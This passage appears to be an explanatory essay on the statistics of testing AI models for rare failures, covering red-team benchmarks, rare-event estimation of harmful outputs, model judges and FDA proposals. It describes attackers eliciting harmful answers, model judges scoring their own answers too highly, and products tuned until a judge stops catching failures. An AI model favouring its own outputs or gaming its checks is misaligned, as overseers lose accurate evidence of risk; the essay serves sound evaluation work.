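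$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. (A two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval, which allows 2.5% on each side, has an upper end of about $3.7/n$.) In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the rule to safety benchmarks such as AdvBench, a set of 520 prompts designed to make a model misbehave.

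| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Chance that a model with this rate passes 520 trials cleanly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 59% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 99.9% |

Seeing no harmful output on 520 independent prompts is good evidence against a 1% failure rate but almost no evidence against a rate of one in 10,000. Kaur concludes that benchmarks are useful for common failures, and that developers should publish the upper limit on the failure rate (0.57% for 520 clean trials) instead of just announcing that they saw no harmful output.

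All three million trials must also pass. If one fails, the tester needs about 4.7 million trials in total, with no further failures, to support the same limit. If the developer repairs the fault instead, the count starts again because the earlier trials tested a different version.

### Why repeating the same prompts is not enough

A developer could also reach three million runs by running 1,000 prompts 3,000 times each. But suppose that one request in 10,000 makes the model fail every time, so the true failure rate is a hundred times the limit the developer wants to claim. There is a 90% chance that the 1,000 prompts include no such request, and then all three million runs will finish without a failure. When failures depend entirely on the prompt, these runs support the same limit as 1,000 runs would, 0.3%.

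The repeats do answer a narrower question. If one prompt produces 3,000 clean runs, the failure probability for that prompt is probably below 0.1%.

Similar prompts cause a milder version of the problem. Kaur uses a standard correction, which divides the number of prompts by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of prompts per template and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 150 independent ones.

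Published results do not always make clear what the developer counted. In Kaur's example, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, now an old model, reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total. The card supports an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that produce such a response, but it does not give the number of bad responses, which is closer to what users would experience.

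### The argument from 1993

Engineers debated whether testing could rule out rare failures in aircraft software long before language models existed. The usual requirement was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993).

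Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long a test of such a system would take. They assumed that each input has the same small probability $p$ of causing a failure, so a program that receives $K$ inputs an hour fails within $t$ hours with probability

$$1-(1-p)^{Kt}.$$

If the probability of failure is one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, the average time to failure is about ten billion hours. Seeing one failure would take an average of 1.1 million years of testing with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

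Littlewood and Strigini asked what a tester can conclude from a period without failures. For someone with no other information, the chance that a program which has run for $t_0$ hours without failing will survive another $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. To have an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the tester must have already seen a billion, or have other strong reasons to trust the program. Engineers can gain confidence in a bridge by overloading it, because a bridge that carries twice the normal load will carry the normal load. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software can't be tested this way, because it fails on particular combinations of events rather than under excessive stress.

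Taking a majority vote among redundant programs does not avoid the need for long tests, because the programs may fail on the same inputs. If three programs each failed independently on one input in a million, a majority would be wrong about three times in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Confirming that a particular set of versions fails independently would take as long as the original test. A vote among several language models has the same problem, since the models may have learned the same mistake from similar training data.

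The argument has influenced practice. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry told assessors never to assume a failure probability lower than one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software, which pushes designers towards separate safety mechanisms. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest level but says that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

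Neither paper proves that testing is always hopeless. Butler and Finelli make an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million-year test shrinks to 16 days. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini stood by their earlier argument but denied having set a single numerical limit for all software. They wrote that cheap computing had made much longer tests possible, and that the doubt had shifted to whether the test environment and the program that checks the results could be trusted.

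### What carries over to AI models

Many AI products fit the exception for slow systems. A clinic's chatbot that answers 100 requests a day would take 82 years to answer three million, but a hundred copies, each taking ten seconds per answer, could do it in three and a half days. Independent requests and reliable verdicts are much harder to get than computing time. The clinic collects only 36,500 real requests a year, and a doctor who spent five minutes on each of the three million answers would need 250,000 hours to check them.

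| Assumption | Deterministic predictive model | Generative model |
|---|---|---|
| Test inputs represent future inputs | Required | Required, and harder to meet in conversations, where the model's replies shape the next input |
| The failure rate is constant | Holds if the model is frozen and its users stay the same | Also requires fixed settings and no supplier updates |
| Each trial adds new evidence about the overall rate | Only if the input is new | A repeat mainly adds evidence about that one input |
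| The tester recognises every failure | A reference standard can often settle it | Somebody has to interpret an open-ended answer |
| A trial reveals only success or failure | The score also shows how close the input was to the threshold | The token probabilities also show how likely a bad answer was |

The final row shows the main difference from 1993. Butler and Finelli considered only whether the program failed, not how it worked inside. A tester with access to a language model's probabilities can measure the probability of a failure that never happened during the test, and researchers have developed several methods that use this ability.

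### Forecasting the worst request

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a request's elicitation probability as the probability that it produces a specified bad output. This probability is tiny for most requests. In a large deployment, much of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a small test will probably not include them.

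The method extrapolates from the riskiest requests in the test. The researchers convert each probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises as $p$ rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, suggests that the share of requests above a high score often follows a simple pattern:

$$\ln(\text{share of requests above } \psi) \approx a\psi + b,$$

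where $a$ is negative. They fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to rarer requests. If the pattern holds, $-\ln p$ shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. The table shows an invented example in which the factor is 0.75.

| Riskiest request in | $-\ln p$ | Chance of a bad output per run | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 1 in 163,000 | Test |
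| 1,000 | 9 | 1 in 8,100 | Test |
| 10,000 | 6.75 | 1 in 850 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 5.06 | 1 in 160 | Forecast |

Running each of 1,000 test requests once would almost certainly reveal no failures, but the forecast includes a request that fails once in 160 runs.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances, using two older Claude models and their base versions. From 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250. When they extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

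Across the experiments, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If the average error covers the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could persuade a developer to release an unsafe product.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence for each substance, rather than of harmful information in general, because a computer can calculate this in a single pass without generating any answers. A model can express the same information in many other ways, so the probability of the fixed sentence usually understates the risk. The requests may also be ranked wrongly if some of them lead the model to a different wording.

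In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues instead sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests and checked them for a key term. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. This is encouraging, but 100 to 500 samples can only measure fairly common failures, so the experiment provides little evidence about requests that fail once in a million runs.

The forecasts also had no error bars and covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of requests. They can help a developer decide what to investigate, but they do not provide an upper limit that could support a certificate.

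### Sampling from a shifted model

Importance sampling estimates a rare failure by making it common and then correcting for the change. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply it to the answers a model gives to one fixed request. They alter the model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often, sample answers from this shifted model, and weight each failure by how much less likely it was under the original. With $k$ sampled answers $x_i$, the estimate is

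$$\hat{Q} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i),$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the answer's probabilities under the original and shifted models, and $h$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model can fail in two ways, A and B, with a total probability of one in 10,000. The table compares two shifted versions of it.

| Answer | Original model | Good shift | Weight | Bad shift | Weight |
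|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 99.99% | 50% | Not needed | 50% | Not needed |
| Failure A | 0.002% | 10% | 0.0002 | 49.9% | 0.00004 |
| Failure B | 0.008% | 40% | 0.0002 | 0.1% | 0.08 |

If 253 of 500 answers from the good shift are failures, the estimated failure rate is $253 \times 0.0002/500$, or 0.0101%, close to the true 0.01%. Ordinary sampling would need about five million runs for the same precision, and 500 ordinary runs would have a 95% chance of producing no failures.

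The bad shift also produces failures about half the time, but almost all are type A. In 61% of tests with 500 samples, no type B failure would appear, and the estimate would be about 0.002%, a fifth of the true value. The tester would see about 250 failures with identical weights and could easily think the estimate was precise.

Real shifted models are far from the ideal. Angell and colleagues tested five fairly small open-weight models on 313 harmful requests. They matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

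These comparisons are less certain for the rarest failures. The reference values came from 10,000 ordinary runs per request. At a true failure rate of one in 1,000 (0.1%), that many runs would typically produce ten failures, giving a 95% interval from 0.048% to 0.18%. At one in 10,000, they would typically produce one. The researchers left out requests that produced no failures in the ordinary runs, so the comparison does not confirm their smallest estimates, some of which are far below one in a million.

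The study also shows that running each request only once can be misleading. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. A precise estimate for one wording of a request is also a poor guide to other wordings. For one request, Phi-4's estimated failure probability was about one in a million, but it rose to 19% for the worst of 25 ordinary paraphrases.

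Angell and colleagues then combined their estimates with extreme value theory, so they no longer needed a fixed target sentence. They used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But they split the requests at random, so both parts contained paraphrases of the same original requests. Predicting the risk of entirely new requests would be harder.

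Later methods can estimate the probabilities of rarer events. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) trained the shifted model by adjusting its weights, and tested the method on artificial events whose probabilities they could determine independently. For one family of events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. On GPT-2, a small and very old model, 128 samples were enough to bring 95% of estimates within a factor of about 16 of the true probability for events rarer than one in ten million. Yang and colleagues warn that testers cannot use the sample weights they have observed to certify that the shifted model covers every route to failure.

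Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model rather than a shifted one, and regularly move computing effort to the partly written answers that seem most likely to end in failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with rare inputs instead of rare answers.

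### Lower bounds that always hold

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, July 2026) presents a lower bound on the failure probability that cannot exceed the true value. Ordinary sampling gives weak lower bounds. If no answer fails, the lower end of the confidence interval is zero, because the test is compatible with a model that never fails. If one of $n$ answers fails, the lower end is only about $0.025/n$.

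Like BEAVER, their program explores part of the tree of possible answers, which branches at every token, and adds up the probabilities of the failures it finds. BEAVER explores the most likely text first. The newer program also favours text whose representation inside the model resembles that of known failures, so it can find bad answers that are very unlikely. If this guidance is poor, the total will be too low to be useful, but it will still be a valid lower bound on the probability of failure.

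The table gives results for two prompts at a temperature of 1, with a budget of about 1,000 generated tokens for each method.

| Model | Interval from ordinary sampling | Lower bound from the tree search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 to 5.2% | 1 in 2.4 million |
| Phi-4 | 0 to 26.4% | 1 in 44 trillion |

Sampling looks weak in this comparison partly because only 12 answers were sampled, which gives an upper limit of 26.4% on the failure rate. More samples would reduce the upper limit, but the lower limit would stay at zero until a failure appeared.

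A lower bound on the failure rate can refute a safety claim. If a developer promises a failure rate below one in ten million for the Llama prompt, the promise is false, because the lower bound is one in 2.4 million. To show that a product is safe, a developer needs an upper bound, because even when the lower bound is near zero, the unexplored part of the tree may contain many more failures.

A positive lower bound may not matter in practice either. At one failure in 44 trillion runs, a service that received the Phi-4 prompt a billion times a day would fail about once every 120 years. The true rate could be much higher, but the bound is not evidence that it is.

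Like BEAVER's bounds, this one covers only one prompt and one set of sampling settings. It also depends on the definition of harm, and in these two tests an answer counted as harmful if it contained any of three listed terms. The proof bounds the probability that an answer contains one of those terms, which may differ from the probability that it would help someone do harm.

### Failures nobody anticipated

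Forecasting, importance sampling and tree search all need a description of the failure in advance. A developer could use them to show that an AI scribe very rarely invents an allergy, and never discover that it sometimes mixes up two speakers with similar voices. Ordinary random testing is less efficient, but it can also find failures nobody had thought of. If reviewers look for anything wrong in 3,000 randomly chosen notes and find nothing, they can rule out a combined rate above 0.1% for all the failures they would have recognised. It therefore makes sense to use the efficient methods for a few known dangers and spend part of the budget on random cases.

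### A different group of users

A test with no failures covers only the population from which the tester drew the requests. A change in the requests that would raise a hospital's limit of 3.65% only modestly can invalidate a much smaller limit. Suppose three million clean trials support a limit of one failure in a million requests, and then one request in 1,000 starts to come from a new group. If the model could fail on all of these, the limit rises to about one in 1,000, and further tests on the old group cannot lower it. To keep the limit at two in a million, the developer would have to be sure that no more than one request in a million came from outside the tested population.

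Few developers could know what inputs a public chatbot will receive. Developers of a factory system are more likely to know if it receives one type of form and software can reject anything else. Monitoring after release can detect a new group of users, but only after the product has begun to serve them.

Popular benchmarks are a poor substitute for real requests. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark with 9,089 real user requests and found that the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the real requests. This does not show that the benchmark prompts differ from real attacks, because the sample represented ordinary use.

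### Attackers who choose the worst input

Even an average failure rate of one in a million offers little protection against attackers, because the model may fail every time on a request they find and reuse. Jones and colleagues exclude attackers who adapt to the model's replies. The Phi-4 result shows how much even an innocent rewording can change a model's behavior.

Testers can hire skilled attackers, but the rule of three does not apply to the attackers' individual prompts. According to Kaur, an expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the last reply, has conducted one trial because the prompts are not independent. A second trial would need a different expert who starts from scratch.

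A failed attack is stronger evidence that a model is safe if the attackers break most unsafe models but few safe ones. Suppose a team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of models that are safe enough for their purpose. If it fails to break a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, the ratio of the team's failure rates on safe and unsafe models ($0.9/0.1$). If the team instead breaks 85% of safe models, the odds fall by a factor of only 1.5 ($0.15/0.10$). To estimate these rates, the developer must first try the team on models known to be safe or unsafe. Even then, the result covers only attackers with similar skills, time and access, and a new attack method may later succeed.

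## Who decides whether an open-ended answer is correct?

An attack on a chatbot counts as successful only if somebody judges the reply harmful, and every other count of failures depends on similar judgments. The testers of IDx-DR only had to compare "detected" or "not detected" with a reference grade, but a clinical note has no single correct wording. Two doctors may write different but equally good notes about the same consultation, and may disagree about whether a detail missing from a third note matters.

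The judge is the person, panel or model that decides whether an answer is correct, and it needs a specification to apply. Pan and colleagues list the lack of an agreed definition of failure among the main obstacles to measuring AI reliability. The judge has much less to decide under "The note fails if it omits or changes a drug, a dose or an allergy" than under "The note must be accurate", which leaves almost everything open.

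### Four ways to judge

| Judge | How it decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rule | A program checks the output, for example that the dose matches the prescription | Ignores whatever the rule leaves out |
| Reference answer | A program measures how closely the output resembles a model answer | Penalises good answers in other words |
| Expert panel | Specialists read the output | Slow and expensive, and specialists disagree |
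| Model judge | A language model reads the output and applies written criteria | Makes errors of its own |

Suppose the reference answer is "amoxicillin 500 mg three times a day for seven days". "A week of amoxicillin, 500 mg every eight hours" is also correct but shares few words with it. "Amoxicillin 50 mg three times a day for seven days" differs by one character and gives a tenth of the dose. A program that counts matching words would score the wrong answer higher. In its questions to outside advisers, FDA (2024) mentioned both comparison with reference text and the frequency and types of errors as possible measures. Counting errors suits clinical notes better, but it requires someone to find them.

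Experts can judge whether an open-ended answer is correct, but they are too slow for large tests, so testers often use a language model as the judge. They give the model the request, the output and the criteria, and ask whether the output passes.

### The errors of a model judge

A judge, like IDx-DR, has a sensitivity and a specificity. The judge's sensitivity is the share of failed outputs it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable outputs it passes.

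*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, tested GPT-5.4 on a narrower task, deciding whether two review comments were similar. The model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs (87%) and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones (97%). With so few pairs, the exact 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 77% to 94% for similar pairs and 91% to 99% for dissimilar ones.

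Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, compared seven model judges with the votes of users on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two anonymous answers. They tested whether a fixed number of human labels gives a more precise result when used to check the judge or to grade answers directly. Direct grading was more precise for all seven judges, though the gap was smaller for stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, even the small GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough that using the judge gave the more precise result. A judge's accuracy on one task is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on another, and we can learn little from users' preferences about whether a model would notice a missing allergy.

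Model judges also vary from run to run. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, found that judges' scores for the same text were inconsistent, and in the worst cases almost arbitrary. When testing a product's consistency, a tester can easily mistake the judge's variation for the product's. If a chatbot answers correctly in all of 20 runs and the judge wrongly flags 5% of correct answers at random, the chatbot has only a 36% chance of a clean record ($0.95^{20}$).

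If a judge wrongly flags 5% of correct answers, at random on each run, running it three times and taking the majority verdict would cut the false alarm rate to 0.7%. Repeated runs would not help if the judge flagged the same 5% of answers every time, perhaps because they contain an unusual abbreviation.

Some judging errors also depend on which model wrote the answer. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) compared nine model judges' scores with expert grades on more than 5,000 answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old, scored their own answers too highly and also favoured answers from other models in the same family.

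### Correcting for a judge of known accuracy

Let $\theta$ be the true failure rate, $p$ the share of outputs the judge flags, $S_e$ its sensitivity and $S_p$ its specificity. The flags consist of failures that the judge catches and acceptable outputs that it flags by mistake:

$$p = \theta S_e + (1-\theta)(1-S_p).$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p+S_p-1}{S_e+S_p-1}.$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation and credits the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978.

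Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 8% of 10,000 clinical notes. The estimated failure rate is $0.03/0.85$, or about 3.5%. Of the 800 flagged notes, about 482 are false alarms and 318 are real failures. The judge misses another 35.

Without the correction, a good product looks worse than it is, and improvements look smaller. If the developer halved the true failure rate, the flagged share would fall only from 8% to 6.5%. For a product that fails more than a third of the time, the same judge would report too few failures.

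### How uncertainty about the judge widens the interval

In practice, testers have to estimate the judge's accuracy from outputs that experts have also graded. If experts have graded $m_F$ failed and $m_A$ acceptable outputs, and the judge has graded $n$ others, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+\theta^2\,\dfrac{S_e(1-S_e)}{m_F}+(1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{S_p(1-S_p)}{m_A}}{(S_e+S_p-1)^2}.$$

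This is the formula from Lee and colleagues, rewritten for failures instead of correct answers. They also make small adjustments for small samples.

Suppose experts grade 500 random notes and find 18 failures, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity on these notes are again about 0.90 and 0.95. The 95% interval for the failure rate runs from 1.2% to 5.9%. If the tester knew the judge's accuracy exactly, the interval would run from 2.9% to 4.2%. The tester could then show that the product meets a criterion of "below 5%", which isn't possible with the wider interval.

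Grading more notes by machine would hardly help, because 87% of the variance comes from uncertainty about specificity. When nearly all the notes are acceptable, a small error in the assumed rate of false alarms has a large effect. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest a small pilot to work out how many acceptable and failed outputs the experts should grade.

### When the correction breaks down

The denominator, $S_e+S_p-1$, is zero for a judge that performs at chance. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) requires the true positive rate to exceed the false positive rate for the formula to be used. A judge can meet this condition and still be useless. If its sensitivity is 0.60 and its specificity is 0.55, the denominator is 0.15, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged share becomes an error of nearly seven points in the estimate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge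 Estimation* (2026) also warns that the interval can widen sharply when the denominator is small.

The estimate can be negative. If the judge in the example flagged only 4% of the notes, the formula would give a failure rate of −1.2%. This happens when the judge flags fewer notes than its estimated false alarm rate alone would produce, by chance or because the estimate of its specificity is wrong. Testers usually replace a negative result with zero, but that zero isn't evidence that the product never fails.

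A change in the judge's accuracy is harder to notice. Suppose a new version of an AI scribe writes longer notes, and the judge's specificity on them falls from 0.95 to 0.93. The true failure rate is still 3.5%, but the judge now flags 9.9% of notes, and the old correction, which assumes a specificity of 0.95, gives an estimated failure rate of 5.8%. The study of scientific reviews had to assume that GPT-5.4 was equally accurate across all 65,704 pairs of comments, although its accuracy had been checked on only 164.

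### Combining expert and machine grades

Experts who grade a random sample to check the judge have also measured the failure rate directly, and it would be wasteful to ignore this. A method called PPI++, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes, starts from the experts' result and uses the machine grades to adjust it:

$$\hat\theta = \bar{Y}_{\text{expert}} + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{large}}-\hat p_{\text{expert}}).$$

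Here $\bar{Y}_{\text{expert}}$ is the failure rate the experts found in their sample, $\hat p_{\text{expert}}$ is the share of that sample the judge flagged, and $\hat p_{\text{large}}$ is the share it flagged in the large sample. The weight $\lambda$ depends on how informative the judge is. Suppose the experts find failures in 4% of their 500 notes, while the judge flags 9% of those notes and 8% of the other 10,000, so the experts' sample was probably a little worse than average. With a weight of 0.37, which is close to optimal for this judge, the estimate falls from 4% to 3.6%.

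| Evidence | Approximate 95% margin at a true rate of 3.5% |
|---|---|
| 10,000 machine grades, corrected using 500 expert grades | ±2.4 points |
| 500 expert grades alone | ±1.6 |
| Both combined, with a weight of 0.37 | ±1.3 |
| Both combined, with a weight of 1 | ±2.0 |

The best combination of the judge's grades and the 500 expert grades is as precise as about 730 expert grades alone, so it saves the experts from grading 230 notes, or 19 hours of work at five minutes each. Trusting the judge fully, with a weight of 1, gives a worse result than ignoring it. The savings are much larger when failures are common and the judge is accurate. If half the notes failed and the judge had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95, the best combination would be as precise as about 2,200 expert grades.

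The formula for a judge of known accuracy is therefore a poor choice for rare failures if experts are grading a random sample anyway. Lee and colleagues derive a condition under which a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity would need about 97% on both to beat direct grading at a failure rate of 3.5%, but only 85% at a failure rate of 50%. The formula does let testers reuse the judge's measured accuracy on the next version of the product, as long as the judge makes the same errors on the new outputs, whereas PPI++ needs new expert grades if the failure rate has changed.

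### When experts disagree

All these calculations treat the experts' grades as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that experts either agree or have a fixed procedure for settling disagreements. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) had 115 pathologists each examine slides from 60 biopsies, and compared their diagnoses with the consensus of three specialists. The pathologists matched the consensus in 75% of cases overall, in 96% of cases of invasive cancer, and in only 48% of cases of atypia, in which cells look abnormal but are not cancerous. Before discussing the cases, the three specialists had all agreed on only 75% of them.

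The study deliberately included many difficult cases, so pathologists probably disagree less in everyday practice. But they only had to choose a diagnostic category, whereas judges of a clinical note have more to disagree about.

An acceptance criterion has to allow for disagreement among experts. An AI system that always matched the specialists' consensus would agree with an average pathologist in the study only 75% of the time, so it would fail a criterion of 95% agreement with one pathologist. The choice of expert can also decide the result. If a lenient doctor fails 2% of an AI scribe's notes and a strict one fails 6%, the scribe meets a 4% limit only when the lenient doctor grades it. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) reports that the FDA contemplates manufacturers fixing the scoring criteria, expert judges and acceptance criteria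 before testing.

One comparison the FDA is considering would require a device only to match a typical clinician. The result may then depend on whether that clinician is a generalist or a specialist, a question the FDA raises in a passage quoted in DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). Matching a typical clinician is also a low standard where doctors themselves do badly. A system that matched the consensus on 60% of atypia cases would beat the average pathologist and still be wrong on 40%. The manufacturer should set an absolute limit on serious errors as well.

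### The FDA's condition on independent judges

The FDA's discussion paper says that expert judges should be independent of both the device's maker and the developer of the underlying model. Innolitics quotes the paper as saying that these expectations "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM". Independence is not yet a rule, but the law firm Crowell & Moring already advises manufacturers to build independent judges into their development programmes (*FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, 2026). The FDA is also considering whether outside organisations could supply clinical experts as judges (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

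Under this condition, an OpenAI model could not judge a chatbot built on another OpenAI model, which would remove the most obvious source of bias towards related models. But models from different companies can still make the same mistakes, and a manufacturer could influence an independent judge by writing its instructions. The condition would be stronger if a third party wrote the instructions, ran the judge and measured its accuracy.

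### Machine verdicts as evidence for a certificate

Innolitics argues that regulators should accept model judges because they make better use of expensive experts. A company could have experts grade 1,000 reports instead of 10,000 and train a model to judge the rest. A model judge can also apply the same criteria to every output and regrade the whole test after each update, which would be impractical for a panel of doctors. These advantages are especially useful for monitoring.

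However, the proposed saving is too optimistic for rare failures. With the judge in the example, 1,000 expert grades and 9,000 machine grades are together about as informative as 1,430 expert grades. They would be as informative as 10,000 only if the judge always agreed with the experts.

In 2024 Innolitics suggested that engineers and radiologists audit the judge's verdicts, with a target of accepting more than 95% of them. That is a weak test when failures are rare. If 3.5% of notes are failures, a judge that passed every note without reading it would be right 96.5% of the time. Regulators should ask for the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately.

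A more serious objection is that developers can tune a product to its judge. Suppose 5% of a scribe's notes contain failures, and the judge detects 90% of them. If the developers keep changing the scribe until the judge stops finding real failures, they may reduce the failure rate to the 0.5% of notes whose failures the judge misses. The product has improved, but the judge's sensitivity to the remaining failures is zero, so the certificate would show none. Developers therefore need to use one judge during development and have an outside tester use the other to produce the evidence.

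Machine verdicts are acceptable evidence for a certificate if experts also grade a random sample from the same test and the reported interval includes the uncertainty about the judge's accuracy. They should not be the only evidence that a dangerous failure is rare. In the example, a random sample of 500 notes that the judge passed would contain only about two failures, so a careful expert check could easily miss a type of error that the judge never catches.
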